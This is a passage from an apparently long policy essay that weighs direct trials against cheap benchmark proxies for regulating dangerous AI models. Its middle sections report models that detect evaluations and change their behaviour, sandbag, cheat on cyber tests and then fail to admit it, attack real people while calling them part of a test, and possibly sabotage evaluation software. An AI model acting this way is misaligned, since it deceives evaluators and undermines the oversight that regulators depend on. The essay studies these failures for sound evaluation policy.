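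**Safety margins** let a regulator accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. NIST suggests leaving a larger margin when a risk is more severe or less certain. With a benchmark, the regulator can widen the margin by lowering the score at which a model counts as dangerous. The table extends the invented example to two other thresholds.

| Score that triggers a flag | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Danger remaining after a pass | Dangerous models passed, per 1,000 submitted | Harmless models flagged, per 1,000 submitted |
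|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 30% | 1.6% | 10 | 270 |
| Medium | 2% | 60% | 0.55% | 2 | 540 |
| Low | 0.5% | 80% | 0.28% | 0.5 | 720 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 8 more dangerous models and flags 270 more harmless ones. This is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is at least 34 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. Lowering it from medium to low catches only 1.5 more dangerous models and flags 180 more harmless ones, so a miss would have to be at least 120 times as bad. That is easy to believe if a miss could lead to a pandemic and a false alarm only delays a release by some months, but harder to believe if the danger is a minor kind of fraud.

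A margin helps only with dangerous models that score a little too low. A model that is dangerous in a way the benchmark doesn't measure could score zero, so no threshold would catch it.

### Calibrating a proxy against occasional direct tests

Occasional direct tests could supply some of the missing evidence. NIST recommends comparing test results with what similar models have done after release. If that information isn't available, NIST suggests taking more measurements in a realistic setting. A regulator could require a novice trial for one in every few models, then check whether the proxy predicted the result.

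Developers have most reason to run a trial on a model that the proxy has flagged, because a good result could clear it. But some trials have to use models that the proxy has passed, because only those can reveal dangerous models it missed. In the invented example, 20 trials of randomly chosen passing models would find no dangerous model about 90% of the time. Trials of models that only just passed, or that have new tools the proxy didn't test, are more likely to reveal a problem.

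The existing data are a poor basis for calibration. Of the nine published evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list, four give no figure for uplift. In the other five, the ratios run from 0.94 to 2.5, all below the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. By that standard, the studies contain no dangerous models, so they cannot show how often a proxy would miss one, only which benchmark scores have so far gone with modest uplift.

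A calibration also applies only to the kind of user in the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors made the mistake of extending CAST's result from a high-risk group of heart attack patients to people with other heart conditions, without direct evidence. Similarly, a benchmark calibrated against trials with lone novices may be a poor guide to what an organised group could do.

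A calibration may be out of date by the time it is published. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took about eight months from its first session to publication. If a company releases a new model every two months, the results of such a trial apply to a model that is four releases old. Barnett and Thiergart add that there may be few generations of models left before dangerous ones appear, which leaves little time to build a record of accurate predictions.

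It would make sense for a calibration to expire when the models change, as well as on a fixed date. The clearest reason for it to expire is a new model that scores higher than any model that was directly tested. New tools or a new way of using the model could also be a reason, even if the score stays the same. New flagship models usually set benchmark records, so a calibration may last only until the next flagship release.

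## How proxies are gamed

A proxy that predicts danger well when a regulator accepts it may stop doing so once developers or models have a reason to change the score. The second premise is that developers who are free to choose will tend towards proxies that are cheap or flattering. Gaming means raising or lowering a test score without a matching change in the target quantity, and it can happen in four ways:

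1. The developer chooses a proxy that suits its model.
2. It tunes the model to the proxy.
3. It runs many tests and reports only the convenient results.
4. The model behaves differently when it recognises a test, whether or not the developer wants it to.

Developers want high scores on coding benchmarks but low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, because a low score lets them release the model with fewer safeguards. Most of the public evidence of gaming concerns developers who wanted high scores, so applying it to safety tests requires an extra inference.

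### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. *EvalSafetyGap* lists four versions of Goodhart's law, which the researchers Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished by mechanism.

The **regressional** version can happen without bad intent. A score depends partly on ability and partly on luck, so a regulator who approves the models with the lowest danger scores also selects for luck. Those models will tend to look more dangerous on a second test than they did on the first.

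In the **extremal** version, the link between score and target holds only over the range where someone has checked it. For example, a model's virology score might predict how much it helps novices when scores are between 20% and 50%, but not when they are between 90% and 95%.

The **causal** version arises when the score and the target share a common cause. For example, general scientific ability raises both a model's quiz score and the help it gives. If the score is lowered but that ability is not, the model may still give most of that help.

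In the **adversarial** version, someone whose aims differ from the evaluator's exploits the gap on purpose.

Retesting with fresh questions corrects for luck but does little about the other three, because the fresh questions have the same weak link to the target as the old ones.

### Choosing, tuning and selecting

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined models' results on standard ability tests into one score and compared it with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks rose closely with general ability, including those on a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer that chose such a benchmark could report progress on safety just by releasing a more capable model. On tests of hazardous knowledge, by contrast, more capable models appeared more dangerous. *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey, recommends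 reporting ability, safe behaviour and openness separately instead of combining them into one safety score.

There is also good evidence that developers and researchers prefer cheap tests. One review cited in the survey covered 445 articles on benchmarks, while Vaccaro and colleagues found nine published uplift evaluations. Only 16% of the benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest could not easily tell a real difference from chance.

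Tuning can happen by accident when test questions leak into the training data. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match a well-known benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, although the leading models showed little or no drop. But in February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on another test, SWE-bench Verified, partly because the leading models it examined could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions from memory.

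When test questions leak into a model's training data, the model looks more capable than it is, which causes false alarms on a test for dangerous capabilities. A developer that wanted a low score would have to make the model underperform, for example by training it to refuse questions in the style of the test or answer them incorrectly.

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote on anonymous answers from two models, provides evidence of both deliberate tuning and selective reporting. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

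The researchers tried the strategy by entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlap, as expected for identical models. A company that published only the higher score would have gained 17 points by luck.

The gain from picking the best score grows with the number of attempts. If a single score has a random error with standard deviation σ, the best of two identical copies will on average score about 0.56σ too high, and the best of 27 about 2σ too high. The margins in the experiment imply a σ of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 22 points too high. Real versions differ in quality, so the top scorer's lead comes partly from being a better model and only partly from luck.

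Singh and colleagues also trained a small model on varying amounts of data from the leaderboard. When the share of leaderboard data rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited.

The lead researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard. The site's operators disputed the size of the effect and denied treating developers unfairly. But a separate episode is consistent with the researchers' findings. In April 2025, Meta announced a high rank for a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation. The version that the public could download ranked 32nd when the site added it.

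None of this shows that a developer has picked a weak biology test to hide a dangerous model, and there is evidence on the other side. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as though it had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, and OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its highest level of danger in cybersecurity, although both decisions were costly to the companies. The second premise is well supported in claiming that developers choose proxies because they are cheap. The claim that developers choose proxies because they flatter the model is well supported where companies compete for high scores, but only plausible where they assess danger. The incentive to choose flattering proxies will grow if a bad result can legally block a release.

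### When the model recognises the test

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model may learn to do the task, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards doing the task properly.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test whether a model follows what it believes the grader rewards or what it believes its developer prefers. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents which said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents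 with the two preferences reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

The early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so further training had made its behaviour depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The model was an older one without its safety training, so these figures are not rates for products on sale. But they show that ordinary training for ability can produce a model whose good test results depend on its beliefs about the test.

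Such a model can adapt to a test only if it recognises one, and recent models often do. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in a UK government test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and judged that awareness of testing had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its own audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's figures come from its system card, as cited in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The 96% and 43% figures measure different things, since a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour. Cheema's essay mainly criticises Anthropic for doing little to estimate whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or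 by how much.

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' results on a safety test with similar decisions in real use. The test measured whether a model working on a long task respects warnings. Surprisingly, all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned that they might be in a test in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of real ones.

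The results depended on what the model guessed the test was for. Models that correctly guessed that it concerned respect for warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with only 22.8% for those that thought it concerned resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose shifted the results strongly. The test cases matched real cases only approximately. Still, a regulator who assumed that test awareness always inflates a model's scores would have corrected these scores in the wrong direction.

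A newer model may react to a smaller hint. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one very obvious cue, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

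A dangerous model can look safe by deliberately underperforming on tests of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that a model might do this on its own or because people told it to (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). If people gave the instruction, the developer would be gaming the test through its model.

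Cheating makes a model look more capable. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five tried to cheat, for example by looking up answers online or probing the test software. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that, when asked, the models admitted the behaviour and called it wrong less than half the time. National Law Review's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They "Cheat"* reports that AISI believes it caught every successful attempt before reporting its results.

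A developer could also use test awareness to excuse a bad result. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In later simulations of the incident, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believes the situation is simulated. That seems right, because a model can be wrong about this in real use too.

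### Vehicle emissions

For decades, car makers gamed the laboratory test that the European Union used to approve cars, which was a proxy for pollution on real roads. Regulators eventually added a more direct test. In the laboratory test, a car stood on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes, with gentle acceleration and an average speed of about 34 kilometres per hour.

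Much of the gaming was legal. Manufacturers could prepare a test car with a fully charged battery and favourable tyres, and they could design engines to perform best at the speeds used in the test cycle. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared official carbon dioxide figures with drivers' fuel records and found that real emissions exceeded the official figures by about 8% for new cars in 2001 and 39% in 2017. A regulator that kept using a correction based on the 2001 gap would have substantially underestimated the emissions of new cars in 2017.

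Volkswagen's software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect laboratory tests. The full emission controls operated during a test, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Around 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software.

Researchers at West Virginia University, commissioned by the ICCT, exposed the problem by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted about 5 to 35 times the limit, while the third car, from another maker, generally stayed near or below it. US authorities followed up and announced the violation in September 2015.

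The laboratory test had stopped controlling nitrogen oxide emissions on the road, even without illegal software. The EU cut its limit for diesel cars from 180 to 80 milligrams per kilometre. Germany's environment agency estimated in 2017 that cars approved under the older limit emitted 906 milligrams per kilometre on the road, and that cars approved under the newer one emitted 507, more than six times the laboratory limit.

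The EU also required new types of car to pass a road test from September 2017, and all new cars from two years later. A tester drives for 90 to 120 minutes through town, country and motorway traffic with measuring equipment attached to the exhaust. At first, a car could emit 168 milligrams, or 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and the EU later tightened this allowance. In later measurements, diesels approved under the road test generally emitted around 100 milligrams or less. Better catalysts and the scandal itself probably contributed to these lower emissions, but manufacturers had little reason to fit and fully use those catalysts when they only had to pass the laboratory test.

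The road test also has gaps, because it counts only trips within set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, and some cars emit much more outside them. But those ranges are wide enough that the easiest way to pass is to build a cleaner car. This is the best argument that more direct tests are harder to game. They rely on fewer inferences between the score and its target, and each inference gives someone a chance to improve the score without improving what it is meant to measure.

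The comparison between cars and AI has an important limit. A model passes a test of dangerous abilities by failing at the task, which is easier to arrange than making a car clean enough to pass its test.

### What gaming does to the danger that remains

In the last section's invented example, raising the proxy's miss rate from 2% to 20% raised the chance that a passing model is dangerous from 0.55% to 5.3% (0.02 / 0.38). If developers caused the higher miss rate by tuning their models to the proxy, the regulator would have trouble noticing, because the share of models flagged would fall only from 63.8% to 62%, which could easily be chance. But the number of dangerous models that pass would rise from 2 to 20 in every 1,000 submitted.

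### Gaming a direct test

Every way of gaming a benchmark has a counterpart in a laboratory trial.

| Route | With a benchmark | With a trial of novices |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Use the quiz on which the model is weakest | Pick a task that depends on manual skill, where a chatbot helps least |
| Tuning | Train the model to fail questions in that style | Make the model refuse questions about the trial's harmless virus but not about other agents |
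| Selective reporting | Run the quiz repeatedly and publish the lowest score | Run several small trials and publish one that found no significant effect |
| Model's own behaviour | Answer wrongly on purpose | Give worse help after recognising that several users have the same unusual task |

The simplest method is to use a small sample. If a model raises novices' chance of success from 10% to 30%, a trial with 20 people in each group would still find no significant difference roughly 60% of the time. The developer could then truthfully report that a direct test had found no significant uplift.

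Developers can also recruit participants who have little motivation or no practice with models. They can give the control group excellent reference material, which improves its results and shrinks the measured uplift without any change in the model.

Using the model poorly has the same effect as using unskilled participants, and it can happen even in a careful test. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling". Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) says that better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could have improved the result.

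In the same test, the median successful run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If the evaluators had stopped every run after 15 hours, they would have recorded at least half of each model's successes as failures. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could set such a limit and attribute it to cost.

Developers can also game the claim that a direct test is infeasible. A developer can ask only laboratories it knows are full to run the test. It can define the effect that a trial must detect so narrowly that the trial would need tens of thousands of people. Or it can show that one enormous trial is impossible without mentioning a smaller one that would have detected any large effect. These tactics leave a written record, so they are easier to catch than a quietly chosen benchmark if the judge reads the record and knows enough to suggest the missing alternative.

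### Preregistration, hidden tests and outsiders

Preregistration means that the developer files its test plan in advance, including the number of participants, the tools, the main measure and the rule for stopping. Hong and colleagues preregistered their laboratory trial. Preregistration works well against stopping early and changing the measure after the results are in. But a developer can preregister a bad trial, so someone has to judge whether the plan could detect a dangerous effect.

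Registering tests in advance also fails if the developer may run private tests first and register only the one it expects to go well. Singh and colleagues recommend that a leaderboard permanently publish every submitted score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions can be tested at once. A regulator could require a similar log of all safety tests. Repeated runs also matter. Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) warns that a single run can greatly over- or understate what a model can do. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 70% of the time, one run has a 30% chance of showing a failure, but the chance that five independent runs all fail is about 0.2%. The comment also recommends that evaluators publish transcripts so that others can see whether a model really attempted the task.

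**Hidden test sets** prevent a developer from training on the questions, at least at first. But when evaluators send questions to a model that runs on its developer's computers, the developer can record them. Singh and colleagues found that companies collected the leaderboard's questions in this way. To prevent this, a regulator would need to run the model on its own machines, forbid the developer to keep the questions, or use each set only once. Hiding the questions also doesn't fix a benchmark that measures the wrong thing, or stop a model from recognising the style of a test it was not trained on.

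More realistic tests can make it harder for models to recognize that they are being tested. Evaluators have built coding tests that several leading models of 2025 could not reliably tell from real work. But according to Infobae, OpenAI finds that models get better at detecting tests with each generation, so a test that seemed real to one model may not seem real to the next. Reading a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test is also becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

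Outside testers have less reason to want a flattering result, and outsiders caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests. The West Virginia researchers could rent or borrow a car without the maker's permission, but AI evaluators need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release or without its safeguards. Anthropic bypassed the UK AI Security Institute for the first time when it released Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). OpenAI, by contrast, has announced that it will allow some form of embedded evaluators, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Testers who depend on an invitation may hesitate to publish a result that could lose them the next one, so a legal right of access would make them more independent.

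Outsiders also need their own tools. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped debug the software their developers used to evaluate them. A model could in principle sabotage such software in order to pass.

Checks after release cover some of what these remedies miss. Since 2020, the European Commission has been able to test cars already on sale and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. An AI regulator could likewise open ordinary customer accounts, repeat a sample of the developer's tests and compare the results with those on file. This would catch a developer that had submitted a specially tuned version, as well as a model that behaves differently in what looks like an official test.

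## Direct tests first or cheap tests first

The fifth premise is that the direct-first rule is worth its cost and delay, even compared with staged testing, which starts with cheap tests. Both rules require a laboratory trial when a model looks dangerous, but only staged testing clears models that pass the cheap tests.

### The case for cheap tests first

NIST recommends staged testing in Practice 4.1 of its draft guidance. Developers can start with automated or otherwise inexpensive tests to show that a model lacks dangerous abilities. If the results are inconclusive or suggest a risk, they should move on to "more costly and precise measurements". The cheap test then only has to identify models that lack those abilities, and its false alarms matter less because a better test follows. NIST also recommends in this practice that developers test a model during training, after training and again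 once it is part of a product, and nobody could run a novice trial at every stage.

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, recommends tiers for a slightly different purpose, to decide which models pose systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. This external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives its author's views, not the Commission's. In the first tier, every general-purpose model takes a low-cost set of ability benchmarks and some quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. A model that scores below a threshold and raises no red flags is generally exempt from further tests unless it is meant for a sensitive field such as medical diagnosis. The others go on to tests for specific risks, such as cyberattacks.

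The second tier also consists of benchmarks, so its tests are more specific than the first tier's but not necessarily more direct. A developer could complete both tiers without anyone watching a novice use the model. One advantage of the first tier, though, is that developers have little reason to lower their scores, because it mostly measures general ability, which they advertise.

In biology, SecureBio, the non-profit that built the Virology Capabilities Test, makes the case for staging in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*. It accepts that uplift studies are stronger evidence than benchmarks, but argues that researchers might manage a proper uplift study once a year, not for every model. A few good trials could support a much cheaper programme of benchmarks. Researchers would find the points in a trial where the model misled participants, then check whether a benchmark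 detects the same mistakes. If a newer model no longer makes those mistakes, it will probably help novices more.

SecureBio has an interest in this argument because it licenses its tests to AI companies, according to its *2025 in Review*. Still, it concedes that wrongly clearing a dangerous model is far worse than wrongly suspecting a harmless one, and the comparison below depends heavily on that.

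### What the tests cost

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and took four people's full attention for more than a year. Building a benchmark isn't always cheaper. METR puts the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, at $2.9 million. A benchmark saves the most money when the developer tests its next model, because rerunning it costs very little, while a new trial needs new participants. METR points out that models beat most of these benchmarks within months, which narrows the gap in yearly costs.

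A trial large enough to be useful would cost more. One with 300 people in each group would cost about $7.5 million at the same price per participant, although it could reuse some of the first trial's preparation.

Running existing benchmarks is cheap by comparison. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 to run one agent through eight benchmarks. *EarlyEval* (2026) gives several hundred dollars for one pass through SWE-bench Verified, and more than $2,200 for the most expensive model on a version that includes images. In one of the most expensive tests in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, which costs about $9,500. Running that test eight times to measure an agent's reliability would cost more than $75,000, about 4% of the price of the laboratory trial.

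In computer security, fairly direct tests are cheap too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. One run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The best Opus 4.6 run took around ten hours, according to Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, which cites AISI's own paper. Ten runs would cost about $850, about as much as the eight benchmarks, so a developer would save almost nothing by starting with a quiz about hacking.

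The network in that exercise had no active defenders, and making a test more realistic can be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the head of the testing company EquiStamp described a request for a benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw would cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and the higher figure is about the cost of the laboratory trial.

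### Who could pay

The developer is the obvious one to pay for the trial. A $1.9 million trial would cost a company at California's $500 million revenue threshold about 0.4% of one year's revenue. But a developer that pays for its own trial can also choose the testers and the design, so it could game the trial in the ways the previous section described.

An industry funding pool already exists on a small scale. Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* announced that the forum, which leading AI companies set up, and the non-profit Sentinel Bio would fund a large laboratory study of novices. The forum had also supported the Virology Capabilities Test. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts reviews the laboratory study's results, and that review determines whether and when they are published. A regulator would need access to the results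 whether or not they are published.

Governments can provide laboratories as well as money. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience had to insert DNA into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a harmless peptide. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* describes a US government programme that offers universities $750,000 to $3 million or more for one-year projects on AI safety. The programme covers other research questions, but each grant is about what a trial costs.

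METR favours pooled company contributions or trials run by government institutes. A compulsory levy, with a regulator choosing the testers, would combine the two. It would also spread the fixed costs, since METR found that adding another model is straightforward once participants are in place.

### An invented comparison

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose 10% of the models that developers submit are dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model costs society 1,000 units, and needlessly restricting a harmless one costs 20. A direct test costs 5 units and a proxy 0.1. The direct test misses 5% of dangerous models and falsely flags 10% of harmless ones. The proxy misses 2% and falsely flags 60%. The tests' errors are independent, so the direct test is no more likely to miss a dangerous model when the proxy misses it too.

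If every model takes the direct test, the average cost per model is as follows.

1. Testing: 5.
2. Dangerous models released: 0.10 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5.
3. Harmless models restricted: 0.90 × 0.10 × 20 = 1.8.
4. Total: 5 + 5 + 1.8 = 11.8.

Under staging, every model takes the proxy, and only the flagged ones take the direct test.

1. Proxy tests: 0.1.
2. Share of models flagged: 0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.098 + 0.540 = 0.638.
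3. Direct tests: 0.638 × 5 = 3.19.
4. Dangerous models released: the proxy misses 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.0020 of all models, and the direct test misses another 0.098 × 0.05 = 0.0049. Together they cost 0.0069 × 1,000 = 6.9.
5. Harmless models restricted: 0.540 × 0.10 × 20 = 1.08.
6. Total: 0.1 + 3.19 + 6.9 + 1.08 = 11.27, or about 11.3.

Staging is slightly cheaper. Now suppose that gaming raises the proxy's miss rate to 20%.

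1. Proxy tests: 0.1.
2. Share of models flagged: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.540 = 0.620.
3. Direct tests: 0.620 × 5 = 3.1.
4. Dangerous models released: (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.080 × 0.05) × 1,000 = 24.
5. Harmless models restricted: 1.08, as before.
6. Total: 28.28, or about 28.3.

Staging now costs more than twice as much as always testing directly. It costs even more than restricting every model without testing, which would cost 0.90 × 20 = 18.

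The result changes if only 1% of models are dangerous.

| Cost per model | Always direct | Staged, proxy misses 2% | Staged, proxy misses 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy tests | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Direct tests | 5 | (0.0098 + 0.594) × 5 = 3.02 | (0.008 + 0.594) × 5 = 3.01 |
| Dangerous models released | 0.01 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 0.5 | (0.0002 + 0.00049) × 1,000 = 0.69 | (0.002 + 0.0004) × 1,000 = 2.4 |
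| Harmless models restricted | 0.99 × 0.10 × 20 = 1.98 | 0.594 × 0.10 × 20 = 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Total | 7.5 | 5.0 | 6.7 |

Here staging wins clearly, and it still wins after gaming.

### What decides between the two rules

Each time the proxy clears a harmless model, staging gains 5 from skipping the direct test and 2 from avoiding a 10% chance of a needless restriction, for a total of 7. If the proxy clears a dangerous model that the direct test would probably have caught, the expected loss is 0.95 × 1,000, minus the 5 saved on the test, or 945. One such mistake cancels the gains from clearing 135 harmless models.

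The ranking therefore depends mostly on how common dangerous models are and what share of them the proxy misses. If 10% of models are dangerous, staging is cheaper only when the proxy misses less than about 2.6% of them, but if 1% are dangerous, staging is still cheaper when the proxy misses up to 28%.

Greater harm also strengthens the case for direct testing. In the first comparison, raising the cost of a dangerous release from 1,000 to 1,300 units is enough to make direct testing cheaper. If the direct test's 5 units stand for the $1.9 million that the laboratory trial cost, 1,000 units are $380 million. That is the expected cost of releasing a dangerous model if the release has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of causing a trillion-dollar pandemic. If the chance is higher, the case for direct tests is stronger than in the example.

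Staging looks better if the errors are not independent. If a model that hides its abilities fools both tests, skipping the direct test loses nothing. At the proxy's 2% miss rate, if every model it misses would also have fooled the direct test, staging costs 9.4 instead of 11.3. This does not apply to a model that games only the proxy, because the direct test could have caught it.

A proxy's miss rate can also rise because evaluators try to save money. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study done with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit on each attempt rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. The higher limit cost about $10 per attempt on average. A developer that kept the lower limit would save a few dollars per attempt and might clear a model that a more patient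 attacker could use.

For leading models in biology, the two rules may already lead to much the same result. These models outperform experts on most of the benchmarks, so a cautious screen would flag nearly all the models. If a proxy flags every model, staging costs 11.9 in the first comparison, which is the cost of always testing directly plus the wasted cost of the proxy.

The fifth premise therefore holds when a model has a substantial chance of being dangerous and nobody has shown that the proxy rarely misses dangerous models, but it fails for models that are very probably harmless.

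### Requiring only disclosure

A lighter rule would let developers choose any test if they published the assumptions behind it. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal goes further, because an inadequate justification can stop development. NIST's voluntary guidance is closer to the lighter rule. It suggests that developers document how their test tasks relate to the abilities they assess and to possible misuse, including uncertainties and limitations.

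A disclosure rule takes little effort to follow and delays nothing. But in the first comparison, a developer could disclose every assumption behind the gamed proxy and the loss would stay at 28.3 unless someone used the disclosure to demand a better test. If a reader spotted the problem and required direct tests instead, the gain would be 16.5 units per model. Disclosure is therefore worth having under either rule, but mainly when someone can act on it.

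### Delay, scarce testers and rivals

Newer models can replace the ones a trial is meant to assess before the trial ends. METR counted four new leading models during the laboratory trial, and notes that companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Suppose delay doubles the full cost of each direct test to 10. In the first comparison, always testing directly then costs 16.8 and staging costs 14.5. Restricting every model the proxy flags, with no direct tests, costs only 12.9, provided the restrictions work. This supports excusing a developer from direct testing if it assumes the worst and protects its model accordingly. After gaming, however, staging would cost 31.4, so delay alone doesn't justify staging.

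METR proposes running trials about every six months and relying on benchmarks for models released in between. If a trial finds a danger, the developer tightens its safeguards. This works only if the release is at least partly reversible and the risk before the next trial is tolerable. AISI points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can remove the safeguards and copies can spread too widely to recall. Developers therefore have to run the direct test before releasing these models.

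Small developers have a fair complaint if a rule treats all developers alike. Vanschoren warns that an overly broad definition of systemic risk could burden small developers disproportionately, and recommends shared testing infrastructure. Staging the tests would help because most small companies make models far weaker than the leading ones, and a cheap screen can clear these weaker models. A small company that builds a leading model should get help with the cost of testing but no exemption. Cost also constrains outside evaluators, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that money now limits academic groups and government safety institutes before technical ability does.

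The shortage of testers is harder to solve than the shortage of money. METR considers talent the main barrier to more trials, especially people who can run the operations. Axios reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks, and often share a single connection to the model with a cap on its use. If five companies each released four important models a year, and each model needed its own trial with four people working for a year, biology alone would occupy 80 people. Two pooled trials a year would need about eight, and later trials should take less work than the first. Demand comes from regulators as well as companies, since METR has piloted risk assessments with five AI companies and gives technical help to the European AI Office. A rule that sent these people to test obviously weak models would reduce overall safety by leaving them less time for stronger ones.

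Rules may also lock in the testing methods in use when they are written. AISI reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. A proxy that separates models well this year may flag all of them next year. This is a bigger problem for staging than for the direct-first rule, because staging requires a regulator to approve particular proxies. Vanschoren would have experts update benchmarks and thresholds every six months and let better methods replace them, but six months is already a long time between updates for a proxy that a regulator uses to clear models.

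Competitors under laxer rules are the most serious difficulty for any rule that causes long delays. AISI found that the best models with public weights were only 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones in cybersecurity. A six-month delay could use up most of that lead, leaving defenders little time to prepare with the stronger models. Governments can at least measure the gap. When NIST tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model with public weights, on the same simulated network, the model reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

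But a rival's laxer testing doesn't make an untested model safer. A developer can reduce the harm from delay by starting the trial sooner, and by giving vetted defenders early access and releasing the model with strong protections while the trial runs. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that external release is no longer the important threshold, because a capable model with bad aims would already cause harm during training or internal tests. Recent escapes from test environments support that concern.

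### A combined rule

Since each rule is better for different models, a regulator could use both. The combined rule would work as follows.

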